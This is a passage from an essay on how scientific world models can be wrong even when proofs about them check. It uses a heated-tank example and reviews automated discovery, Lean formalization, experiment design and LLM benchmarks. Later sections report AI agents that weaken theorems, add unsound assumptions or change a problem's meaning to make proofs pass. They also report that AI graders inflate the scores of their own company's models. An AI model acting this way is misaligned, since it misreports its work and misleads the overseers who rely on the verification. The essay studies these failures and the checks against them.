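AI Hilbert recovered all 17 laws in its developers' comparison, while PySR recovered 10 and the regression part of AI-Descartes, without its prover, recovered 12. These counts include formulas that were right except for merged or slightly inaccurate constants. The comparison is uneven because the other programs had only data, often ten noisy rows, while AI Hilbert had axioms that in many cases were enough to derive the law with no data, so the results are better evidence of how much a good theory helps than of which search method is best.

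In another experiment, AI Hilbert needed 71 noiseless data points to recover Kepler's third law when it had none of the axioms, and 46 when only the axiom about the centre of mass was missing.

The program can also use data to reject an axiom. The researchers gave it the axioms for how time slows on a moving clock, along with a false one from Newtonian physics, and told it to leave out either the false axiom or the relativistic one it contradicts. Based on measurements from atomic clocks, the program dropped the false one.

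If the axioms can't fully account for a law, AI Hilbert returns the part they don't explain. I think this is its best feature for safety work. With axioms for only the heater and the room, the unexplained part of the tank's model would be the constant 0.0446, and the woman would see it labelled as such.

AI Hilbert works only with polynomials, so it can't directly handle the tank's exponential or axioms that contain derivatives. It also struggled with large problems, such as those with more than 15 variables and proofs of degree 20 or above.

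### Derivations that a computer checks

Most scientific theories exist as derivations in papers, and these contain mistakes. In *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022) rewrote several of these derivations in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They started with Langmuir's theory.

The textbook derivation of Langmuir's formula divides by several quantities without stating that they must be nonzero. Lean rejected those steps until the researchers added the missing conditions as premises. They also defined the formula as an object that later proofs can use, and proved that the surface holds no gas at zero pressure, so that limit of the theory does not need to be tested again.

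An error in their own paper shows why this is useful. In the first version, one equation used the number of empty sites instead of the total number of sites. Lean would have rejected the equation at once, but the researchers and the peer reviewers all missed the error, and a reader eventually found it.

Bobbin and colleagues had more trouble with a 1938 theory of gas that settles on a surface in many layers. One step in the theory's derivation equates a constant with the pressure at which the gas condenses. They could not get the original argument for this step to work in Lean, so they listed the claim as a premise. The rest of the derivation is certain if that premise holds, and anyone reading the proof can see the premise.

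Lean's conventions can also surprise a scientist. The researchers first defined a constant quantity as one whose derivative is zero. But Lean sets a function's derivative to zero wherever it doesn't exist, so a quantity that jumps could have satisfied their definition. They had to add a condition to rule this out. A proof about the tank could contain a similar slip, in which every step is valid but the statement means something slightly different from what the engineer intended.

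### When the wrong model passes

All these methods compare a model with what the modeller already knows. If she doesn't know about the reaction, they can favour the wrong model:

| | Fitted model | Constant deleted | True equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 °C with the heater off | warms by 0.045 °C a minute | stays at 20 °C | warms by 0.05 °C a minute |
| At 100 °C with the heater off | cools | cools | keeps heating |
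| From 20 °C at full power | levels off at 63 °C | levels off at 65 °C | passes 80 °C and keeps heating |

Suppose she requires a tank at room temperature to stay there, and a hot tank with its heater off to cool. The true equation fails both requirements, even though they sound like basic physics, and the only model that passes both is the one with the constant deleted. That model has correct units and signs and no unexplained heat, and its simulator converges. A theorem prover could derive it from an energy balance with two heat flows, and Lean could check the derivation.

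Physics does not require a liquid to react, so a model without a reaction violates no physical law. It could accurately describe a real tank of water.

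## Choosing experiments that could refute a model

The woman can't tell from the laws of physics whether her liquid reacts, so she has to test it. Any reaction would barely show below 38 °C, and she would need about 1,400 rows of data to detect it there, but a few measurements would be enough where the effect is larger.

### A straight line that should fail

Her thermometer is bad at measuring rates of change, but she can avoid measuring them by keeping the heater at one setting, waiting an hour or two until the temperature stops changing, and reading the thermometer once. That reading has an error of only 0.1 °C.

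Suppose she does this with the heater off and at 0.4, and reads 20.5 and 37.7 °C. If the tank only gains heat from the heater and loses it to the room in proportion to the temperature difference, its settled temperature must rise in a straight line with the heater setting, whatever the constants are. The line through her two readings therefore predicts the settled temperature at every other setting. The last column divides the gap between the predicted temperature and the tank's temperature by the typical error in measuring that gap, which combines the errors in all three readings.

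| Heater setting | Straight line (°C) | Real tank (°C) | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 50.6 | 52.9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 59.2 | passes 80 | – |

At 0.3, inside the old range, the gap is about 0.16 °C. She could shrink the error by repeating the readings, but a room 0.2 °C cooler on the second day would produce a gap just as large. At 0.7 the gap is 2.3 °C, which no plausible draught explains. That reading refutes every model with only steady heating and proportional cooling, whatever its constants. It doesn't show that the cause is a reaction, since a heater that delivers disproportionately more power at high settings would also bend the line.

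An experiment that is good for measuring a model's parameters can be useless for refuting it. Suppose she trusted the straight line and wanted to measure its slope as precisely as possible without leaving the old range. She should then take half her readings with the heater off and half at 0.4, because widely spaced points give the most precise slope. But a straight line fits any two points, so these readings could not show that the line is wrong.

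### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a general way to score an experiment before running it. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If model m has probability p(m), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

Two equally likely models have an entropy of 1 bit, and a model that is certain has an entropy of 0. The *expected information gain* of an experiment d is the entropy now minus the average entropy after seeing the result y:

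EIG(d) = H[p(m)] − E_y H[p(m | y, d)]

Suppose the woman gives equal probability to the straight line and the true equation, and treats both sets of predictions as exact. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that she notes only which prediction the reading is closer to. At 0.3, the predictions are so close that the nearer one is right only 78% of the time. The remaining entropy is −0.78 log₂ 0.78 − 0.22 log₂ 0.22 = 0.76 bits, so she expects to gain 0.24 bits. At 0.6 or 0.7, the nearer prediction is almost certainly right, so she expects to gain almost 1 bit.

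Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, describe how biologists use such scores to work out which genes switch on which others. Ideker and colleagues start from all the simplest networks that fit the data, predict what each would do if the experimenter forced certain genes on or off, and choose the experiment with the highest entropy over the predicted outcomes. The score is 0 bits if eight networks all predict the same outcome and 3 bits if each predicts a different one. Atias and colleagues instead choose the experiment on which some pair of best-fitting models differ most, and this did better than the entropy score in their comparison.

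For the tank, the two rules can select very different settings. An experiment can provide at most one bit of information about which of two models is right, so once a setting of 0.6 separates them, expected information gain provides no reason to use a higher one. Choosing the largest difference in predictions leads to full power, where only one model predicts that the tank will overheat.

Lindley's measure also treats all knowledge as equally valuable. He applied it to experiments meant "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An engineer with a safety proof does have a decision to make, so she should care most about experiments that distinguish models where her proof holds from models where it fails, and much less about experiments that refine the cooling rate.

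### The model that nobody listed

Both rules choose between models that have already been written down. Suppose the woman notices the unexplained heat in her fitted equation and lists two explanations: the heater draws about 1% of its power when off, or the room is at 20.5 °C. These models predict the same liquid temperature at every heater setting, so the expected information gain from heating the tank is zero. The best experiment is to hang a thermometer on the wall. It reads 20.0 °C, so the heater explanation gets a probability of nearly 100% and she stops. She has followed the procedure correctly, but her answer is wrong because the true explanation was not on her list.

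Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *BoxingGym* that expected information gain assumes the model describes the real distribution of outcomes, which in general it doesn't. Adding "something else" to the list of models hardly helps, because that option makes no predictions to compare. A more practical defence is to reserve some experiments for conditions that the proof covers and the data don't, even if all the models predict the same result there. The reading at 0.7 is such an experiment, and she could have chosen it without thinking of a reaction.

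### A robot scientist and its yeast

The best-known attempt to automate the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment began with yeast. A biologist can delete one gene from a yeast cell and see whether the cell still grows. If the gene coded for an enzyme needed to make an essential amino acid, the cell won't grow unless it is given the missing substance. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives an example in which a strain with one gene deleted grew when given prephenate but not when given chorismate, so the missing enzyme must be the one that turns chorismate into prephenate.

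*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that proposed which gene makes which enzyme, ran growth experiments with a laboratory robot, and discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the system had eight gene-deletion strains and nine substances to feed them, singly or in pairs, which makes 360 possible experiments. The choice of experiment mattered because running them all would have taken more than 180 days, and the most expensive substance cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest.

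Finding the cheapest sequence of experiments is NP-hard, as Craven explains, so the robot used an approximation. It estimated the total cost of starting with each test by multiplying the expected number of further tests by the average price of the other tests, then adding the test's own price. Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and the other tests cost 100 on average. A test costing 10 that can only confirm or rule out one hypothesis has a three in four chance of leaving three hypotheses, which need up to two more tests. Its expected cost is 10 + ¾ × 2 × 100 = 160. A test costing 50 that splits the hypotheses two and two leaves one more test, so its expected cost is 50 + 100 = 150 and the robot chooses it.

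For the same accuracy, this strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest remaining experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The robot also needed no more rounds than the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. But for five of the eight strains, it could not narrow the answer to a single enzyme because the substances needed to separate the last few hypotheses weren't available. No strategy for choosing among those 360 experiments could have fixed this failure of identifiability.

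Biologists already knew the answers in that test. Adam, a larger robot that the same group commissioned at the end of 2005, looked for new answers. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes its work on enzymes that yeast was known to have but whose genes nobody had identified. Adam looked up genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, searched yeast for similar genes, and tested the candidates with up to 1,000 growth experiments a day.

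Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers checked three of those conclusions with manual experiments and found support for six more in the literature. This is good evidence that a machine can make modest discoveries on its own.

One of Adam's conclusions was wrong, or at least unjustified. It concluded that the gene YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase, after experiments with 11 substances agreed with that prediction. This result was statistically among the strongest of the 20. However, the gene is involved in a system that regulates metabolism through enzymes called kinases, and this could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast could not represent kinase control, so Adam could not have proposed that explanation or designed an experiment to test it. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may do both jobs.

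Other automated laboratories search for conditions that work well instead of testing explanations. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review, describes a robotic system that optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of conditions. This is efficient, but a search that concentrates on promising conditions isn't designed to find those where a model fails.

### How well language models experiment

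BoxingGym tests whether language models can choose experiments and learn from them. It contains ten small simulated worlds, each a probabilistic program from a real science. Two involve the dugongs and falcons that language models had already modelled from fixed data. The agent runs up to ten experiments, such as asking for the falcon population in a given year, and then makes predictions. Gandhi and colleagues compared the expected information gain of each chosen experiment with that of the best of 100 random ones. Of the six models they tested, GPT-4o came closest to matching the best random experiments.

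The agents often predicted better when the researchers hid what the data were about. Sometimes a model made a strong assumption, for instance that a signal fades evenly in all directions from the origin, and kept it after more experiments. A version of GPT-4o that could write and fit its own statistical programs did not reliably do better. It tended to choose formulas that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, which is the same mistake that hides the tank's reaction.

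The scores also provide little information about the unlisted model. The researchers calculated information gain using the true program, so an experiment scored well if it would help someone who already had the right structure and needed only the parameter values. An experiment that exposed a wrong structure might not score any higher for doing so.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate exploring from testing. In their scheme, WorldTest, an agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and may reset it to the start at any time. It then faces a changed version of the environment, with a task that requires understanding how the original works. AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, some of which imitate growing plants or sandcastles. There are three tasks for each:

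- Choose, from six options, what the hidden part of the final picture looks like.
- Notice when one of the rules changes.
- Reach a given arrangement of the grid without using resets.

People beat all five language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on every kind of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts, while each model had one attempt.

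People explored differently from the models. About an eighth of people's actions were resets, and another eighth were doing nothing and watching. Together, these made up less than 7% of each model's actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets to test hypotheses, but say a further experiment is needed to show that this causes their higher scores. The models often kept to a rule they had learned even after recognising that new observations contradicted it.

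All these models are now old. In 2026, Rodionov's strongest agent finished every level of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require exploration, in fewer than half the actions people needed. People may well have lost their lead on grid worlds too. Altered scientific laws are still harder, and even GPT-6 missed part of the law more than half the time.

### Adding up evidence without fooling oneself

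An agent that can run many experiments can also run them until one happens to support its idea. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present POPPER, a system designed to prevent this. One language model proposes a test of a claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and another carries it out on existing data and reports a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*,

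e = 1/(2√p)

and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the claim if the product reaches 10.

If the gene has no effect, each test is like a fair bet, with an average e-value of 1. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, never going into debt, has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching £10. The chance of accepting a false claim is therefore at most 10%, even though the system may stop at any point and chooses each test after seeing earlier results.

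For ZAP70, the first test found nothing (p = 1) and halved the stake to 0.5. The second had p = 0.0088, which multiplied the stake by 5.3, to 2.7. The third could not be completed, and the fourth had p = 0.00047, which multiplied the stake by 23. The published total is 30.8, about half of what these figures give, so the incomplete test apparently halved the stake again. Both totals are above 10.

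The researchers created false claims by shuffling columns of data, and measured how often each method accepted one. The target rate was 10%. The first column of the table covers published findings from six fields, and the others cover claims about genes and two immune system molecules.

| Method | Published findings | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
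| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

In the relevance check, a language model judges whether each test bears on the claim. The guarantee depends on this check, because rejecting an irrelevant hypothesis proves nothing about the gene. It also depends on the agents calculating p-values correctly. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims about interleukin-2, because the bets weren't fair and so the theorem about fair bets didn't apply.

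POPPER did about as well as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians and was almost ten times as fast, but the group was too small to detect modest differences.

For the tank, the hypothesis to refute would be that no mechanism is missing. A typical settled reading at 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.2 and an e-value of about 1.1, so it barely changes the stake, while one at 0.6 multiplies the stake by more than 2,000. But POPPER's tests used only existing data, and the woman's existing data stop at 38 °C.

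POPPER's guarantee also protects against the less dangerous error, which is reporting a reaction that doesn't happen. That error would waste some of her time, while missing a real reaction could burst the tank. POPPER missed 36–42% of the true claims in these tests, so its failure to find a reaction would be weak evidence that there is none.

### When the best experiment is dangerous

A program could search for failures without risk by trying thousands of heater schedules in a simulator and reporting any that take the liquid above 80 °C. It would find none in the model without a reaction, so the search is only useful if it covers every model that still fits the data.

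If it does, it can also show what to measure. In the models that fit the woman's record, full power is safe only if the reaction adds less than about 0.03 °C per minute at 20 °C. She therefore knows that a real test has to measure this rate of warming, and roughly how precisely.

She could test the tank itself by raising the heater setting in small steps and stopping as soon as the settled temperature no longer falls on the straight line. The evidence is suggestive at a setting of 0.5 and clear at 0.6, when the liquid is only at 47 °C. If a laboratory has already shown that the reaction adds at most 0.1 °C per minute at 20 °C, the earlier calculation for all the models that fit suggests that a setting of 0.6 would be safe because it keeps the tank below 50 °C.

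Without the laboratory's bound, the safety of the experiment depends on what it is meant to find out. Her six rows of data can't rule out a reaction strong enough to overheat the tank at 0.6. Small steps reduce the danger only if problems develop gradually. At T2, a cautious series of tests might have shown nothing unusual until the solvent decomposed.

Dangerous experiments are usually better done on a small scale. The tests after the T2 explosion wrecked test cells instead of a plant, and running them beforehand would have shown that the company's account of its process was incomplete. A few grams of liquid lose heat much faster for their size than a full tank does, so a sample that stays cool doesn't prove that the tank will. The chemist has to measure how much heat the sample releases and use that number in the tank's equation.

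Some systems can't be tested on a small scale. A government could distinguish between the two epidemic models that predict the same first month by immunising 40% of the population and waiting, but under one of the models the disease would keep spreading. Measuring how long patients stay infectious is a harmless way to distinguish them. When no harmless test exists, the proof has to cover both models.

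## How a model's errors can disappear behind a proof

Suppose the woman with the tank skips the experiments. Her fitted equation matches her record, her employer wants to run the heater at full power, and she has a verifier that can check whether doing so is safe.

### A correct proof about the wrong tank

The fitted equation is

dT/dt = 0.0446 − 0.0934(T − 20) + 4u

She asks whether a liquid that starts at 20 °C can ever pass 80 °C if the heater setting u can take any value from 0 to 1. At 64 °C, the right-hand side is 0.0446 − 4.1096 + 4u. Since u is at most 1, this is at most −0.065, so a liquid at 64 °C is always cooling. The liquid can therefore never warm past 64 °C, and it stays at least 16 °C below the limit.

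A proof checker would accept every step. But in the real tank, at 64 °C and full power, the reaction adds about 1.06 °C a minute and the liquid warms by a net 0.66 °C a minute. The net heating at full power never falls below about 0.6 °C a minute, so the temperature never levels off. It passes 80 °C after about 50 minutes and, if the true equation still holds at such temperatures, reaches 120 °C eight minutes later.

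| Stage | Claim | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Between 20 and 37 °C, with the heater at or below 0.4, the readings match the equation to within the thermometer's error | Yes |
| Model | The tank obeys the equation | Nearly, up to about 40 °C |
| Proof | Under the equation, T never passes 64 °C at any heater setting | Yes |
| Advice to the employer | The tank is safe at full power | No |

The mistake enters between the first and second rows, where "fits the data below 38 °C" becomes "is how the tank behaves". Nobody argued for this step, and it may have gone unnoticed. The verifier required an equation, and the equation didn't include the temperature range of the data it was fitted to. After this step, "is safe" follows by valid logic.

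*Error laundering* happens when a guess in a model comes to look like an established fact because a proof or a later model relies on it. Before the proof, anyone who asked why the tank was safe would have heard about six readings, and might have asked what happens above 38 °C. After the proof, they hear about a theorem instead and may not think to ask about higher temperatures.

The missing reaction did no harm while the heater stayed at or below 0.4, but the proof gives the employer a reason to use full power, where the reaction matters most. A program searching for the fastest safe way to heat the liquid would choose full power too. The review *Towards Safe World Models* describes this as a general problem with planning, which can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

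### The chance that the model is wrong

When a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the other possibility. Applied to a world model, their formula is

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

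Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most 10⁻⁹. The engineers think there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and a 1% chance of harm if it is. Then

P(harm) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴

The risk is then one in 2,000, half a million times the proved figure. Lowering the proved figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change this risk, but halving the doubt about the model would halve it. For the tank, 1% is far too low, because the real liquid reacts so strongly that an hour at full power is certain to overheat it.

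The 5% and the 1% are invented, and Ord and colleagues admit that such numbers are very hard to estimate, but they argue that even crude guesses can show when a tiny probability means little. They cite a study's estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A safety proof may be more reliable than a typical paper, but even a one in 1,000 chance that its model is wrong would add far more risk than the proved one in a billion, unless a wrong model almost never led to harm.

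If the model is wrong, a moderate risk could be higher or lower than the report says. But when the reported risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

Ord and colleagues identify three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Formal proof helps greatly with the third. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the theory is adequate, a 95% chance that the model applies it well, and a 98% chance that the calculation is correct. The whole argument then has a 92% chance of being sound. A proof checker that eliminated every calculation error would raise this to 94%, a useful improvement that leaves most of the doubt in place.

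The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics and knew the stakes were high, but even a correct calculation from their model would have given the wrong answer.

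A key analysis in the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that similar collisions happen naturally in space without destroying stars and planets. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%.

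The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, later a proponent of provably safe AI, and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the report's argument. Every observer lives on a planet that has survived so far, however dangerous such collisions are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was still tiny. The report's conclusion was probably right, but its original argument supported it less than people had thought.

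Some claims are far stronger than any argument can support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had worked on the Large Hadron Collider's safety case spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Almost all of the remaining risk is then the chance that the argument is wrong.

### How a guess gets lost

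The tank's fitted cooling rate hides part of the reaction's heat, and the remaining clue, the unexplained constant, is easy to delete. The error then affects anything else that uses the model. Suppose another engineer uses it to write an emergency plan. For a liquid at 80 °C with the heater off, the fitted equation predicts cooling of 5.6 °C a minute, while the real tank cools at 2.8 °C a minute. The plan is supposed to protect people if the proof is wrong, but it depends on the same mistake.

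Publishing a number can make it look better supported than it is. If a researcher publishes a cooling rate fitted to six readings and five other papers repeat it, a program that counts mentions will find six sources for a single fit. INDRA's belief score has this weakness. Language models could add to the problem if one model's guess goes into a technical report and another model later treats that report as scientific literature.

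Repairs can also hide a guess. Suppose a chemist does suspect a reaction and adds a term of unknown strength q:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 20) + 4u + q × 2^((T − 20)/10)

The verifier can no longer prove that full power is safe, so somebody asks an AI agent to repair the proof. The agent adds the assumption that q is at most 0.03. Under that assumption the theorem is true, because at 70 °C the liquid cools at every heater setting, although by as little as 0.04 °C a minute. But the real q is 0.05, so the proof doesn't apply to the real system. It is still more convincing than the original proof, because the model now includes a reaction and the false assumption is a single line among many.

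Even an honest caveat may be lost when a proof is passed on. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal version and the deployed system. A manager who reads only the word "verified" learns none of this. Ammann raises a related problem for ARIA's programme. An organisation that receives a proof from another needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. A second factory might reuse the certificate for a larger tank of the same liquid, although a larger tank usually loses heat more slowly relative to its volume.

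People who want a particular verdict are also more likely to build a model that gives it, which Ord and colleagues call expectation bias.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

A proof checker can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one the engineer had in mind. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says each gap between them is a substantial difficulty.

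Here are three ways to get the tank's specification wrong. Each of these formal statements would compile, and each has an easy proof:

- "For every heater schedule, there is a time at which T is at most 80." This is true of every tank that starts at 20 °C, including one that later explodes.
- "If T never passes 38, then T never passes 80." Someone might add the condition to keep the model within its data, but it makes the statement true of any liquid.
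- "If the heater setting is above 1 and below 0, T never passes 80." No such setting exists, so the statement holds whatever the tank does.

A careful reader would catch these, but a change in the arithmetic is much harder to notice. Suppose an agent has the correct equation but stores temperatures as whole thousandths of a degree, because proofs about whole numbers are often easier. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another rounds the answer down. At 69 °C, the exponent in the reaction term, (T − 20)/10, should be 4.9 but becomes 4, so the reaction appears to add 0.80 °C a minute instead of 1.49.

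At 69 °C and full power, the rounded equation predicts that the liquid cools by 0.1 °C a minute, but the real liquid warms by 0.59 °C a minute. Lean would accept a proof that the tank never passes 69 °C. The formula in the file looks exactly like the correct one, and the proof contains no mistake.

*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) had AI agents translate problems from different areas of scientific computing into Lean. Without enough guidance, the agents could silently change a problem's numerical meaning, introduce unsound assumptions or weaken the theorem they were supposed to prove. Compiler feedback mainly helped them fix syntax errors and failed searches for existing theorems. Access to relevant libraries helped them finish individual proofs.

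Neither helped as much as what the researchers call *semantic contracts*. In a semantic contract, a human expert fixes how the formal version represents each quantity, which assumptions it may make, and how it must relate to the original problem. For the tank, a contract might say that temperatures are real numbers, that the heater can change at any moment, and that nobody may assume a limit on T. This would prevent the rounding error and the second bad specification above, but it would not supply a missing reaction unless the expert knew about it.

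Letting the same AI write the model, the specification and the tests is especially risky. If a language model treats the heaters as the only source of heat in a heated tank, it will leave the reaction's heat out of the dynamics and may add a test that the temperature levels off at full power. The world model will pass that test because both contain the same error.

A proof assistant rejects an AI's bad proofs, but no such program exists for specifications. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, for example by *fuzzing*, or trying many automatically generated inputs. An engineer could generate temperature curves, including some that pass 80 °C, and check that the specification rejects those. This would immediately reveal the error in the first statement in the list.

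According to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), some translation tools make the problem worse by assuming that the program meets the requirement. Suppose the heater setting must never exceed 1, but a bug lets the controller send 1.2. Such a tool could reject the correct translation because the program violates it, and choose a weaker one that the program satisfies.

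Another idea is to have the AI ask questions before it writes anything. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tested this on 189 tasks in Lean, allowing up to three or ten questions per task. The questions helped in some conditions but not others. A simulated developer with access to reference information answered them, so the experiment didn't test the method with real users. The woman could say she wants the liquid to stay below 80 °C, but if an AI asked whether anything besides the heater warms it, she would sincerely answer no.

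### Why a second AI may agree

A different language model can check the work, but how much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined many models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers recorded whether the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

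| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer, if they guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

Suppose an engineer asks two models the same questions and investigates only when they disagree. If the first set is representative, she would miss about 60 of every 100 questions that both get wrong, because the models would give the same wrong answer. Using models from different companies helps only a little. Pairs from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

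Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the others' answers. The markers gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, because a marker accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Some inflated the scores of models from their own company even more. A reviewer AI could likewise approve a flawed world model if it would have made the same errors.

These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as agreeing on a mistake, and this would affect accurate models most. Choosing an answer from a list is also very different from writing a model of a tank. But there is at least one case of such agreement in scientific modelling. When Huang and colleagues altered the law for how much light a solution absorbs, all fourteen of the language models they tested found the familiar part and none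 found the complete altered law.

### Which remedies would have saved the tank?

*Provenance* is a record of where each part of a model came from and how somebody checked it. For the cooling rate, the entry might read "least squares, six readings, 20 to 37 °C, heater at or below 0.4". A program could compare this with the states that the proof covers and report that the proof relies on the equation up to 64 °C, which is 27 °C beyond the data. It would give this warning even if nobody had thought of a reaction. In a stricter version, the equation would not apply above 37 °C, and the proof would fail because the liquid reaches that temperature within six minutes at full power.

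Of the remedies that would have caught the tank's error, this one seems to take the least effort. It works less well for models with many variables. If a model has 20 independent variables and the data cover 90% of each variable's range, the data cover at most 12% of the combinations. Nearly every proof would then trigger a warning, and people would learn to ignore the warnings.

Keeping detailed records seems practical even when AI writes quickly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one specialist directed a fleet of AI agents. Every registered theorem has a traceable history, and errors go into append-only logs. The paper doesn't claim that others could get the same results.

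Ammann also wants ARIA's tools to preserve the history of formal work, including failed attempts. Her planned database would store a theorem only with a proof, so everything in it would be true, apart from errors in the proof checker or its axioms. But the theorem about the woman's tank would qualify, because it is a true statement about the woman's equation. The database would also have to record what evidence supports the equation, or users could trust the theorem because it is proven and miss errors in the equation.

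A held-out test would have helped only if its readings came from outside the old range, like the settled reading at a heater setting of 0.7.

Widening the over-approximation also helps less than one might hope. Suppose the woman allows for unexplained heating of up to 1 °C a minute at every temperature, which looks very cautious because it is about seven times her typical error in measuring a rate. The proof still works, with a maximum of about 75 °C. But above about 68 °C, the unexplained heating in the real tank exceeds this allowance, because the reaction grows much faster than her data suggests.

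The same calculation can give an expert something more useful to check. The proof that the liquid stays below 80 °C still holds if unexplained heating adds up to about 1.5 °C a minute, which for this tank is about 10 kilowatts. The woman could therefore ask a chemist whether anything in the liquid might produce 10 kilowatts of heat at 80 °C, instead of asking the chemist to approve an equation. A chemist who knows the liquid can answer this without reading the proof, and would probably say that something in it could produce that much heat.

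Good questions matter because experts miss a lot when they only read. The collider's safety report had a flaw that went unnoticed for years, and peer reviewers missed a wrong equation in Bobbin and colleagues' first paper on chemical proofs. Ammann expects audits to become more important as AI writes more of the proofs, because "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

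They also recommend looking for independent arguments. Suppose each of two models has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. But if 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a mistake they share, such as a mechanism missing from every textbook, the chance is about 2.1%. Adding a third model of the same kind would lower it only to 2.0%.

The models therefore need different sources of evidence, which two language models working from the same six readings don't have. A better pair would be the woman's equation and a chemist's measurement of the heat from a small sample. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider is an example of this approach. Its first argument is that any black holes would vanish almost immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous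 ones. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case where the one before it is wrong, and the last relies on observations of stars.

Run-time monitoring can save the tank after everything else has failed, as long as the monitor doesn't hide the error by adjusting the model. Suppose it changes the model's cooling rate to match each new reading. When the liquid is at 60 °C, the updated model fits perfectly and predicts a peak of 70 °C. At 68 °C it predicts a peak of 76 °C, and it doesn't predict a breach of the limit until the liquid is at about 71 °C. Switching off the heater then would still prevent the breach, but a monitor that compared the readings with the original model could have raised the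 alarm at 60 °C.

### The case for writing the model down

Supporters of explicit models can fairly reply that the alternatives hide errors more thoroughly. A neural network trained on the woman's record would also have to guess what happens above 38 °C, and nobody could find a suspicious constant of 0.0446 among its weights. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, networks with compressed internal states may lose information about hazards or make that information hard to audit. Networks that generate video can produce convincing footage that gets the physics wrong.

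Human judgement can be just as hard to inspect. For example, an outsider could not have checked the Himeji staff's trust in their inhibitor line by line.

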